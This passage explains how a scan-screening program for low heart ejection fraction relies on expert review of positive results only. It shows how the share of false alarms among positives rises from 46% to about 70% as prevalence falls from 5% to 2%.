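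Expert review in this arrangement can remove false alarms but can't catch a weak heart that the program classifies as normal, because no expert sees that scan. The program therefore has to flag too many scans rather than too few. The share of positive results that are false alarms also depends on who is scanned. All the patients in the study had been referred for an echocardiogram, and about 5% had a low EF. Of those with a positive result, 46% did not have a low EF. If the sensitivity and specificity of the first group held in a population where 2% had a low EF, that share would rise to about 70%.
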